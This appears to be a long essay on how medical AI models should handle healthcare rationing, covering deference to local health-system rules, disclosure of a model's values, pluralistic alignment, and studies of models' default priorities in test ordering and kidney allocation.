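The model starts with health alone so that people can see what the later steps change. The next step requires information about who is paying, and the name of the country may not be enough. According to the World Bank, benefits under Tanzania's community health funds used to differ between districts of the same region, and members could use only the facility where they had registered.

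The model also has to distinguish binding rules from advice. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design* (Oortwijn, Jansen and Baltussen, 2021) compared eight assessment systems and found that committee recommendations were binding in Germany and at NICE but only advisory in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Scotland and Thailand. In those six, a model that treated a recommendation as final might refuse a drug that the minister had decided to fund.

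An essential medicines list names the drugs that a health system has decided its public facilities should supply. It ranks above the threshold because a decision about a particular treatment should override a general rule. If a model applied the Thai threshold to dialysis, it would advise against a treatment that Thailand has chosen to cover, and so overrule the institution it was supposed to follow. The model should therefore use the threshold only where no specific decision exists. In the example, the monitor costs $4,000 per QALY and nobody has made an exception for it, so the threshold applies.

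Stock is different again, because a shortage doesn't reflect anyone's priorities. If the model recorded the shortage of A as a reason to prefer C, the clinic might keep using C after A was back in stock. The record should name each rule, its date and the reason for it, so that the nurse can spot an outdated list and the patient knows what to appeal against. An auditor could also use the record to check whether the model changed the advice for a reason the ministry never adopted.

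### Missing, unknown and conflicting rules

A country without a health technology assessment body may still have treatment guidelines and a medicines list, which the model can use. *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* finds growing agreement on three criteria: cost-effectiveness, priority to the worse off and protection from financial ruin. The model could fall back on these for decisions that the guidelines and list don't cover. But the local population hasn't chosen how to weigh the criteria, so a model that weighs them is using its developer's judgement and should say so.

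The model can reduce the guesswork by testing whether its advice depends on the threshold. For India, the method of Pichon-Riviere and colleagues gave a threshold of $487 per QALY under one spending target and $2,534 under another. A treatment that costs $200 per QALY is good value under both thresholds, and one that costs $6,000 is poor value under both. At $1,000, the answer depends on which spending target is used. The model has no authority to make that choice, so it should show the clinician both results.

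If the model doesn't know where the patient is, it should ask. Language is a poor guide to location, and a traveller's phone may show a different country from the one where they are insured. If the model gets no answer, it can still explain how urgent the symptoms are and what each treatment does, and state which local facts would change its recommendation. Assuming without saying so that the patient is in the developer's country would be worse, since most large developers are in places where clinics have far more money than average.

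Following the local health system is harder when its authorities conflict. Colombia used to have one benefit plan for people in formal jobs and another for poorer people, with fewer than half of the same entitlements. Congress repeatedly deferred the money to equalise them. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ordered equal plans, on the grounds of equality and non-discrimination. Before the ruling, a model that followed the payer's rules would have correctly offered poorer Colombians less. Afterwards, it would have had to choose between the court order and benefit lists that officials had not yet rewritten. The order ranked higher in law, but it could not by itself supply a clinic with drugs. The model would have had to tell the clinician both what the patient was entitled to and what the plan was currently supplying.

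The same approach works for regional and national rules in general. Where the constitution gives a region control of its health budget, the region's decision applies, and it may be more generous than the national minimum. If the decision is less generous than a national entitlement, the model should point out the entitlement and leave the dispute to people who can resolve it.

When a patient can pay privately, the public threshold no longer applies to the price of the drug, but it still applies to any public resources the treatment uses. Someone who buys an Alzheimer's drug may need several brain scans to check for bleeding, and if a public hospital does them, other patients wait longer. Private payment also removes only the objection to public spending, so if the health system refused a drug because it was too dangerous, that objection still applies.

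### Official priorities and local habits

Developers could adapt a model much more cheaply by training it on local medical records to do what local doctors do. That would be a different policy from following the health system's official decisions, because records also reflect shortages, hurried consultations and private opinions about who deserves care. A model that learned from the European doctors who ration by age would turn their habit into something like a rule.

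The argument for following a health system rests on decisions that people can see and challenge, so it gives authority to official priorities but not to doctors' habits. Those habits are still evidence of what is possible. If a drug is on the medicines list but a clinic hasn't had it for two years, the local doctors' practice of prescribing something else is evidence about supply, not evidence that the country has decided the drug isn't worth having.

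Official rules can also have little effect in practice. Guzman (2022), in *Three Approaches to Improve a Practical Guide on Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes*, argues that guidance on fair process should look beyond which structures a country has and assess whether the country complies with them and how well they perform. A committee may publish its criteria and still have no influence on what hospitals buy. A model that follows such a committee's decisions will often recommend care that patients can't get. It is still better for the model to keep the official rule as the default and report each time that practice differs, because adopting the unofficial practice would hide the difference.

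### People whom the rules exclude

Some health systems deny ordinary care to undocumented migrants or charge them more than they can pay. An AI that followed the payer's rules would tell a doctor that such a patient isn't covered. That might be legally correct, but her lack of coverage doesn't change her diagnosis, the urgency of her symptoms or which treatment would help her most. The AI should give the doctor all of this information before discussing who will pay. It should also look for lawful routes to care, such as emergency treatment, maternity services, infectious disease programmes and charities.

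Even finding out who pays for care can put a patient at risk. If she answers a question about her immigration status and the answer goes into her medical record, the police may be able to get it. A question about her health coverage would usually be enough to identify the payer.

It is harder to decide whether a model should help carry out the exclusion, for instance by putting migrants at the bottom of a waiting list. Some limits on who is covered are ordinary. A tourist's insurer at home can pay, and a regional fund needn't cover the whole country. But the case for deferring to local institutions is that they answer to the people affected, and this case is weakest for undocumented migrants, who usually can't vote and may be afraid to appeal. The World Bank's inclusiveness criterion and Daniels and Sabin's bar on discrimination both count against excluding them, even if a large majority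 of citizens support it. A developer can refuse to build the ranking without claiming any right to set the country's health budget.

Human rights law gives a firmer basis for that refusal. According to the World Bank, every state has ratified at least one treaty that includes some part of the right to health. The fullest interpretation of that right is General Comment 14, issued in 2000 by the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights. It lists core obligations that states must meet whatever their resources, including providing essential drugs and ensuring access to health services without discrimination, especially for vulnerable groups. It also tells states not to limit equal access for asylum seekers and people in the country illegally. However, a general comment is an interpretation of a treaty, not a treaty itself, and the United States has signed but never ratified the covenant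 that General Comment 14 interprets.

As a minimum standard for an AI's advice, these obligations are much clearer about equal treatment than about how much care patients should get. A model can follow "don't recommend less because of the patient's nationality" anywhere without extra resources. "Provide essential drugs" is harder to follow in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which spends $21 per person a year on health, because a recommendation can't supply a missing drug. Under General Comment 14, richer states should help poor ones meet their core obligations. The right to health also does not forbid priority setting. The World Bank reads it as requiring states to set priorities fairly and to justify any step backwards, such as charging for primary care that used to be free.

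The floor does affect what the model writes down. When a clinic has run out of a drug on the essential list, the model should record it as "needed but unavailable", because "not recommended" would make the shortage look like a medical decision. Across a million consultations, those entries would let a parliament, court or donor count the patients whom the system had promised to treat and didn't.

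## The view that medical AI should disclose its values and let users set them

Under each of the three previous views, someone sets an AI model's priorities before the patient arrives. Supporters of a fourth view want developers to disclose a model's tradeoffs and let users change them. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made an early case for this in *Computer knows best?* (2019) by examining Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to help doctors choose cancer treatments.

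Oncologists at a New York cancer centre trained Watson. It took details from the patient's record, searched more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which McDougall took to mean that it favoured the longest possible life. Some patients would rather live for less time and feel better. They could still discuss the list with their doctor, but McDougall thought this came too late, because they would be reacting to a ranking based on someone else's values and might not realise that it involved values. Hospitals could adapt Watson to their local guidelines and available drugs, but patients could not adapt it to their own priorities.

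McDougall wanted systems to be "value-flexible", so that the patient's goals shape the ranking from the start. In an invented example, one treatment gives 14 months of life with constant nausea and another gives 11 months without it. A patient who counts a month with nausea as 0.6 of a healthy month, and a month without it as 0.8, should prefer the second treatment, by 8.8 healthy months to 8.4. A patient who is less bothered by nausea, and counts a month with it as 0.75, should prefer the first, by 10.5 to 8.8. Watson would have ranked the two treatments the same way for both patients.

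### Advice or decision?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected in the same journal that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how machine learning could use large datasets to personalise treatment, and failed to distinguish giving advice from making a decision. The first objection is mostly about terminology. The second has some merit, since a system could learn what similar patients chose, but a woman who wants comfort may otherwise resemble many women who wanted to live longer.

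The third objection is the most serious, because Watson left the decision to the doctor and patient. But Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, concede that Watson supports a decision partly by producing its own answer, and that its role can range from little influence over the decision to full control of it. A tired oncologist with ten minutes per patient may take the first green option.

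Di Nucci and colleagues also question the evidence IBM used to promote Watson, which measured how often it agreed with doctors rather than patients. In an Indian study, Watson agreed with specialists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. In a Thai study, it agreed in 83% of cases overall, and some of the disagreement arose because local oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States. Both studies counted it as agreement if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere on Watson's green or amber lists.

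Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring whether patients who see Watson's list make choices that match their stated values more or less closely than patients who don't. Researchers already use this measure, called value-congruence, to test decision aids such as leaflets that explain treatment options. Debrabander and Mertes also distinguish two ways Watson could affect autonomy. The way it presents results may affect how well patients decide, while the way it produces knowledge may affect whether they can act on their decisions. Value-congruence would help address McDougall's original worry but not scarcity, since a choice can match a patient's values and still use money that would do other patients more good.

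### One boy and three advisers

Language models made it much easier to build medical AI whose values users can set, as Yu and colleagues showed when they asked GPT-4 to consider the case of the short 14-year-old in three different roles. They contrast him with an eight-year-old who has very little growth hormone because of a mutation, and whose treatment would be uncontroversial. The 14-year-old has always been at about the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone level peaked at 8 in a stimulation test. American doctors treat anything above 10 as normal, while doctors in many other countries use a cutoff of 7. So even if cost is ignored, his result is low in the United States and normal in many other countries.

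According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended the hormone when told to act as the boy's specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when told to represent the insurer. This early demonstration, with one case and one model, showed that a short instruction can reverse a recommendation. It did not show that GPT-4 accurately represented any real insurer or parent.

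Yu and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable, but they stress that the values of competing parties are fundamentally incompatible. If the boy and his insurer want different things, no setting will satisfy both. The person reading the answer also may not be the one who wrote the instruction. If the insurer deploys the model, the boy's parents may see a well-argued refusal without knowing that the insurer had told the model to answer from the insurer's point of view.

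### Labels for a model's values

In 2026 a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of Yu's co-authors, proposed "Values In the Model" (VIM) labels. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the group wanted to address the problem that some tools may favour saving money, while others favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. One of the proposal's examples is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting and perhaps physiotherapy. Both answers are medically defensible, but neither reveals the financial interest behind it.

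Testers would produce a label by giving the system a large library of short cases in which values conflict. In one, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and the staff must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Among clinicians surveyed for the proposal, 47% gave priority to her autonomy and 53% to preventing harm. Patients, insurers, ethicists, health officials and others would also judge the cases, so the library would record how each group divides and would not need a single correct answer.

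The label would then show how often the system agrees with different groups. For example, it might agree with most insurers in 80% of cases but with most patients in only 55%. The label would also show whether the system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether it withholds care to save resources for other people. Developers would have to disclose any viewpoint they had deliberately trained into it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) explains that the labels would separate "allocative" values, which concern resources and business models, from values about an individual's care, such as tolerance of risk. This distinction is useful because a system's preference for comfort care at the end of life could reflect either respect for patients or the lower cost of that care.

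Clinicians and patients would read the label when they use the system, and hospitals could read it before buying. It would resemble the nutrition label on food, but a model's values are harder to measure than sugar content. A small pilot by Basu suggests that these values may differ between heart disease and cancer, so one overall score could mislead. Developers may also train later models on the test cases, so the testers would need to keep replacing the cases. The growth hormone example shows that a deployer can change the answers after the test. The label should therefore describe the product in use, including the deployer's instructions. The proposal also includes a log of what each system recommends in practice, which could reveal a change that the label had missed. According to the proposal, no existing organisation has all the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to run such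 a scheme.

Even an accurate label of a medical AI's values doesn't give a doctor enough information to judge its advice. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* imagines Alice, who would accept severe discomfort from chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. A system trained to maximise years of life might still recommend palliative care, perhaps because it estimates that chemotherapy won't give her enough time. To decide whether to follow that recommendation, Bob needs the system's estimate of how long Alice would live with each treatment and the reasons for that estimate, as well as its goal.

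### The Human Values Project

A label that compares a model with patients or clinicians requires data on what those people would choose. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) describes a doctor with one free half-hour appointment tomorrow and two patients who need it: a 58-year-old man with weak bones and high cholesterol, and a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Doctors disagree about such cases because they weigh urgency, the years of life at stake and the cost of a later hospital stay differently. Kohane doubts that there is a single correct set of preferences, but had to use the judgements of one doctor, Kohane himself, on 200 pairs of patients as the study's standard.

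*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) therefore calls for an international effort to collect such judgements on a far larger scale. The effort's main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what lay people and professionals decide in many clinical situations and what they think the decision should be. Harvard Magazine reports that the project aims to test models in the Indian countryside and in Chinese and American cities, compare their decisions with each community's, and find out whether developers can adjust the models to local values. When an audience member asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, Kohane replied that models can and should reflect such differences.

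Recording people's views as well as their decisions would help researchers distinguish a community's priorities from the effects of its shortages. But choices between pairs of patients can show only which patient a community would see first, not what it would give up to provide a second appointment. To estimate the threshold k, researchers would need to ask about money or other services, or measure what the health system already produces. Even a very good survey records a district's opinions, not a decision by anyone responsible for its health budget.

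### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, which are ways a model could use information about people's differing values.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. For the committee choosing between the 20 dying patients and the 2,000 people with a mild skin complaint, the model would set out the case for each choice and any reasonable compromise. This would help the committee deliberate, but the committee would still have to decide how to spend the money. Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population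 agrees with it. A popular proposal to put migrants last could pass that test, so the researchers allow further restrictions imposed from above. They also warn of false balance if a model gives weak and strong answers equal standing.

A steerable model adopts the perspective the user requests, within limits. If a user asks it to compare the 30-year-old woman and the 80-year-old man from the earlier example, it should call her case more severe under Norway's definition and his more severe under the Dutch one. These definitions are precise enough for an auditor to check the answer. An instruction to "answer as a Norwegian would" is much vaguer, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that such broad categories can produce stereotypes.

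Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 60% of local people would give the free appointment to the man with diabetes, the model would choose him in 60% of repeated runs. That could help a ministry predict the results of a public consultation. But if the model were used to allocate appointments, chance would decide between two patients, and an identical pair at the next clinic might get the opposite result. If one person in ten would put migrants last, the model would do so a tenth of the time. Current models don't behave this way. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that they usually repeat the same choice even when doctors are divided.

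Researchers have begun to test all three forms in health care. The *VITAL* (2025) dataset contains 13,601 situations that involve values and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, drawn from moral dilemmas, health surveys and opinion polls. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses it to evaluate a method based on different roles. Chandak and colleagues object that VITAL involves weighing health against things like religion and the environment, which is not necessarily how doctors reason about a patient.

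For rationing, steerability is the most useful of the three once a health system has adopted a rule, but Overton pluralism is more useful while people are still debating which rule to adopt. Neither determines who may choose the rule.

### Settings that affect other patients

A patient can choose between longer life and comfort because she will live with the result, but she can't decide alone how much of a shared budget to use. In the earlier example, drug A adds 0.30 QALYs for $200 and drug B adds 0.32 for $3,200. A clinic with $20,000 and 100 patients could give everyone A and gain 30 QALYs in total. If each patient could set the threshold, each would have reason to set it high enough to get B. The clinic could then treat only six people, for a total gain of 1.9 QALYs.

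Keeping k out of the patient's hands isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose a patient can multiply the benefit and harm of treatment, B and H, by some number m to show how much their health matters to them. Treatment is then worthwhile when

m × [p × B − (1 − p) × H] − C/k > 0

Dividing by m gives

p × B − (1 − p) × H − C/(m × k) > 0

So a patient who doubles the importance of their own health in effect doubles k. For the man with a 15% probability of illness, the $500 medicine had an expected gain of 0.01075 QALYs, too little to justify displacing 0.02 QALYs in the middle system. If he set m to 2, the gain would count as 0.0215 and he would get the medicine, although his illness, the drug and the budget had not changed.

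The health system can use average values to decide which treatments to fund, and patients can use their own values to choose among them. Average values will sometimes fit a patient badly. For example, if the cheaper of two drugs causes a slight tremor, most people may hardly mind, but a violinist could lose her livelihood. Her doctor is well placed to explain why the usual rule doesn't suit her, and the health system can decide in advance what kinds of exception it will accept.

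| Setting | Who should control it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life or more comfort; willingness to accept risk, injections or travel | Patient, among the funded options | The patient lives with the result |
| How much of the patient's own money to spend | Patient | The money is the patient's |
| Whether a general rule fits this case | Clinician, with a recorded reason | It takes knowledge of the patient, and others can review it |
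| The threshold, extra weight for severe illness, and priority for scarce beds or appointments | The public, through its institutions | Other patients bear the cost |

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists considerations that might decide who gets a ventilator, including the chance of survival, age, dependants and responsibility for the illness. It describes AI as an opportunity to make such values explicit. Doctors should not be able to adjust the weights of these considerations at the bedside, because they could then move a smoker down the list by giving more weight to responsibility, without having to defend the decision.

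The patient's settings need protection from the payer too. Most people leave software on its default settings, and an insurer could save money by making comfort the default for everyone over 80. A model should ask patients what they want before it ranks their treatments, and it should act on their answers. The models that Basu tested acknowledged the patient's stated values every time, but usually changed their recommendations only modestly.

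### Patients who cannot choose another system

Labeling an AI model with its values, as food is labeled with its ingredients, helps people less when they can't choose a different model. A woman at the only public clinic in her district has no such choice, and she may never see the label or be able to read its language. Basu, who built the test cases from the records of people on Medicaid, notes that a mismatch between a model's values and a patient's may matter most where patients have little power to override the advice. Chandak and colleagues point out that although models differ, a patient encounters only the one the clinic uses. Patients can sometimes change doctors or get a second opinion, but patient-facing models come with no comparable safeguard.

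Disclosure can still help her if someone else acts on it. A hospital can reject a model whose label shows that it ranks treatments by the insurer's costs, and a patients' group can compare the labels of models used in rich and poor districts. Her doctor can also correct for a known bias if the clinic gives doctors enough time and doesn't penalise them for departing from the model's advice. If nobody has the power to change the model or overrule it, the label may only give her a reason to distrust the one source of advice she has. A right to have a clinician reconsider the recommendation would help her more than a detailed label.

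## What priorities current models show by default

A model used in a district's only public clinic has default priorities even if nobody chose them. They can't be neutral, because a treatment plan either includes a blood test or leaves it out. A model that ignores cost is in effect treating every drug and scan as free, and one that imitates doctors also copies their rationing.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's defaults. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with physicians under several prompts. For one patient, none of six models differed detectably from the physicians under one prompt, but five did under another.

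### Three times the doctors' bill

In October 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* published a study comparing the cost of the care that AI models and doctors recommended for the same visits. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes how Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues used 200 anonymised notes from American outpatient and emergency visits. They gave each model the facts the patient had presented with, asked it for a plan, and compared this with the doctor's plan. Separate language models extracted the orders from both plans, and the researchers priced them at Medicare's 2026 rates. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) gives the results for 20 general-purpose models.

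| Average cost per visit | Physicians | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| The rest, mainly referrals to specialists | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

The care that the models recommended averaged between $209 and $599 a visit, depending on the model, and even the lowest average was more than twice the doctors' figure. The models also suggested nearly twice as many new medications as the doctors did. Systems built specifically for medicine did not recommend less.

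The extra testing was concentrated in the 133 visits where the doctor had ordered no tests. Each model added tests in 45% to 79% of these visits, usually general screening tests such as a blood count, a metabolic panel, and checks of thyroid function, cholesterol and long-term blood sugar. The researchers compare this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The models may have learned the habit from text written by doctors who fear lawsuits, or from raters who preferred thorough answers. The cost comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

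The researchers also tried prompts that told the models to be cost-conscious or extremely unwilling to spend money. Both made the plans cheaper, but the plans still cost more than the doctors' did. Taken literally, the second prompt should have produced plans cheaper than the doctors'. One possible reason it didn't is that "unwilling to spend" doesn't specify how much health benefit each dollar must bring. A model could follow the instruction by dropping an expensive scan and keeping five cheap blood tests that the patient doesn't need.

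### What the extra $217 would have to buy

Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included care that clinical guidelines support and the physician had omitted, so their higher cost isn't necessarily waste. The doctors' $97 could be too low if some of them withheld beneficial care because of its cost.

Whether the extra $217 a visit is worth spending depends on how much health it produces, which the study didn't measure. At the estimated American threshold of $95,958 per QALY, it would have to produce 0.0023 QALYs per visit, or about 20 hours of full health. Finding an occasional case of untreated diabetes might be enough. At Kenya's estimated threshold of $612, it would have to produce more than four months. Kenyan laboratories charge less than American ones, but even at a tenth of the cost, the extra care would have to produce about 13 days of full health per visit, which is a lot to expect from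 routine screening.

Extra tests can also do harm. Laboratories usually set the normal range so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. A comprehensive metabolic panel reports 14 results. If these were independent, a healthy person would have a 51% chance of at least one abnormal result. The real chance is lower because the results are related, but some healthy patients will still return for more tests. The $314 covers only the care that the original plan recommended, not these follow-up tests.

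Clinical notes are an imperfect record of what the doctor knew. A doctor might have seen that the patient looked well, or remembered a normal blood count from last month, without writing either down, and the models had only the notes. Medicare's prices reflect what a plan would cost an American insurer. They don't account for the two-day journey a referral means for a patient in rural Malawi, or for the nearest laboratory having run out of supplies.

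Researchers in Nigeria avoided the first of these problems by having physicians see the patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two outpatient clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's comments. On-site physicians evaluated and treated the same patients, then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so a model's default priorities can strongly affect which drugs people get.

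*Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) describes an Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases. The errors were concentrated on questions that also divide doctors. These results probably differ from the American findings because the two studies set different tasks. A model may correctly answer that a test is unnecessary and still add it when writing a whole plan. The Israeli researchers also didn't test how the models respond to a patient who insists. In *Asking the Chat Whether to Get Tested?* (Gueta, 2026, in Hebrew), one of them, the family doctor Dean Ariel, says that models have become much better at standing firm when they recognise a danger, but that patients can eventually persuade them.

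### Fifty dilemmas

The cost study compared models with one doctor per visit, so it couldn't show how much doctors would have disagreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues examined such disagreement with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Physicians reviewed 110 cases drafted by a language model, rejected 60, and edited about half of the rest. Twenty-five American physicians then answered each case once, and 12 models answered each case ten times.

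The researchers wanted to infer a decision-maker's values from choices, because what people and models say they value can differ from what they do. They used four values that are standard in medical ethics:

- autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes
- beneficence, or acting in the patient's interest
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- justice, or balancing individual and public goods fairly

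Each recommendation scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it violates and 0 otherwise. Let Δ be the first recommendation's score minus the second's, and s the share of answers that favour the first. The researchers look for the weights w that best fit the choices across all 50 cases:

log(s / (1 − s)) = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose discharge promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence and is neutral on the other two. The differences between holding and discharge are then −2 for autonomy, +1 for beneficence, +2 for nonmaleficence and −1 for justice. With equal weights these cancel out, and the formula predicts an even split. If the weight on nonmaleficence is 0.5 higher than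 the weight on autonomy, and the other two weights equal each other, it predicts that the decision-maker will hold the patient 73% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into percentages that add up to 100. Their conversion magnifies differences, so a gap of 0.5 between two weights gives the higher-weighted value nearly seven times the share of the other. The percentages are useful for comparing decision-makers, but they don't mean that a doctor bases 44% of a decision on autonomy.

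The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of them. But the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided physicians. Even when the models weren't told to choose, about 99% of responses recommended one of the two options.

The models' answers depended more on the ethically important facts than on the wording. In three models that the researchers tested further, rewording the dilemmas changed fewer than 9% of answers, while reversing those facts changed 23%. Asking the identical question again changed 3%. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a patient who read one would see a balanced discussion and no sign that the model reaches the same conclusion almost every time.

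Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The finding that these models differ from the physicians is more reliable than any ranking of a model's four values. When other physicians rescored the recommendations, pairs of them agreed on a score only 59% of the time on average. The new scores changed the top value for half of the models, but the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same.

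The physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so they can't represent all American doctors, let alone doctors in Kenya or Thailand. Developers also replace their models often, and priorities measured in one version may not carry over to the next. The justice score is also too broad for decisions about scarcity, because spending more on the worst off and saving money to treat more people could both count as justice, although they often conflict.

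### One model in place of many doctors

Consistency is usually good in rationing, since two patients with the same illness and wishes shouldn't get different care because they saw different doctors. Variation among doctors often has little to do with what patients want. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that doctors' beliefs about treatment predict regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences do.

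But replacing many doctors with one model also removes the variation among their recommendations. Suppose doctors split 60–40 in favour of a scan for a certain kind of back pain. Of 1,000 patients, about 600 get a scan. If one model advises all 1,000, it recommends a scan to everyone or to nobody. If the hospital has room for 600, recommending a scan to everyone creates a queue, and recommending it to nobody leaves the scanner idle. When one doctor decides against a scan, there is a 60% chance that a second doctor will recommend one, but asking the same model again will probably produce the same answer.

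Uniform advice also makes mistakes harder to notice. When doctors disagree, researchers can compare patients who had the scan with similar patients who didn't. If every clinic follows the same model, there may be no comparison group. A software update could also reverse the advice for everyone overnight. But an auditor who finds a bias in the model can get it corrected everywhere at once, which is impossible with thousands of doctors.

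Chandak and colleagues call this risk a deployment monoculture. They found no evidence that the 12 models were less varied than the physicians, so a clinic could consult several models with different priorities. Someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers.

### Choosing between two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models simplified choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' answers with people's answers in earlier experiments.

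In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were much less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers.

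A second experiment showed how the models combined several attributes. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Many models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages or health, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Under rules like these, no advantage in the other attributes can make up for a disadvantage in the deciding one.

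In cases designed to divide people, the models put more weight than people did on the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less weight on waiting time and obesity. A health system that shared Sweden's principle of human dignity would object to ranking patients by their future working hours, but a hospital might not know that its model was doing this.

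The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on real records from the American transplant waiting list. For each of 20 kidneys, the models chose one of 15 medically compatible candidates and, in a separate task, ranked all 15. When the researchers left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women more often than women's share of the candidates would predict, while Gemini 2.0 Pro favoured men. With all the information included, the choices were closer to the actual mix of men and women. The models' stated reasons were often waiting time or distance from the donor.

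Checking whether each group is selected in proportion to its share of candidates isn't a complete test of fairness, since one group might have waited longer or live closer to the donor. In one example, the models gave the lowest rankings to two candidates who could accept a kidney of any blood type, apparently because the others had fewer chances of a match, which is a defensible reason for unequal results. A gender skew whose direction depends on which company's model the hospital bought is harder to defend.

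### What 3,960 examples changed

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether a little further training could bring models closer to people's choices. In an earlier experiment, 132 people had each made 40 kidney decisions. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on the first 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested the models' predictions on the remaining ten. They compared the results with those of a decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions.

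| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training | Before, with a coin-flip option | After, with a coin-flip option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the models began little better than chance. Training improved all of them substantially, and their preferences about drinking and dependants became closer to people's. But the best language model did only about as well as the decision tree, whose rules a hospital could read and check.

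The models also learned to flip a coin, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A ministry therefore couldn't rely on this training to teach a model which cases are difficult enough to refer to a committee.

The experiment shows that a few thousand examples can change a model's priorities. But the examples recorded the preferences of volunteers, most of them in Western countries, and no transplant authority had adopted those preferences as policy.

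### Blaming a patient without refusing treatment

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) found models far more willing to leave the choice to chance. The study described two patients who needed the same treatment, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

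The models held the patient almost exactly as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42. But when asked who should get the kidney, 68% of people chose the patient without the harmful habit. Models using extended reasoning chose that patient only 9% of the time, and other models did so 25% of the time. Most models preferred a random choice. The models also rated it more unfair to decide based on the behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people.

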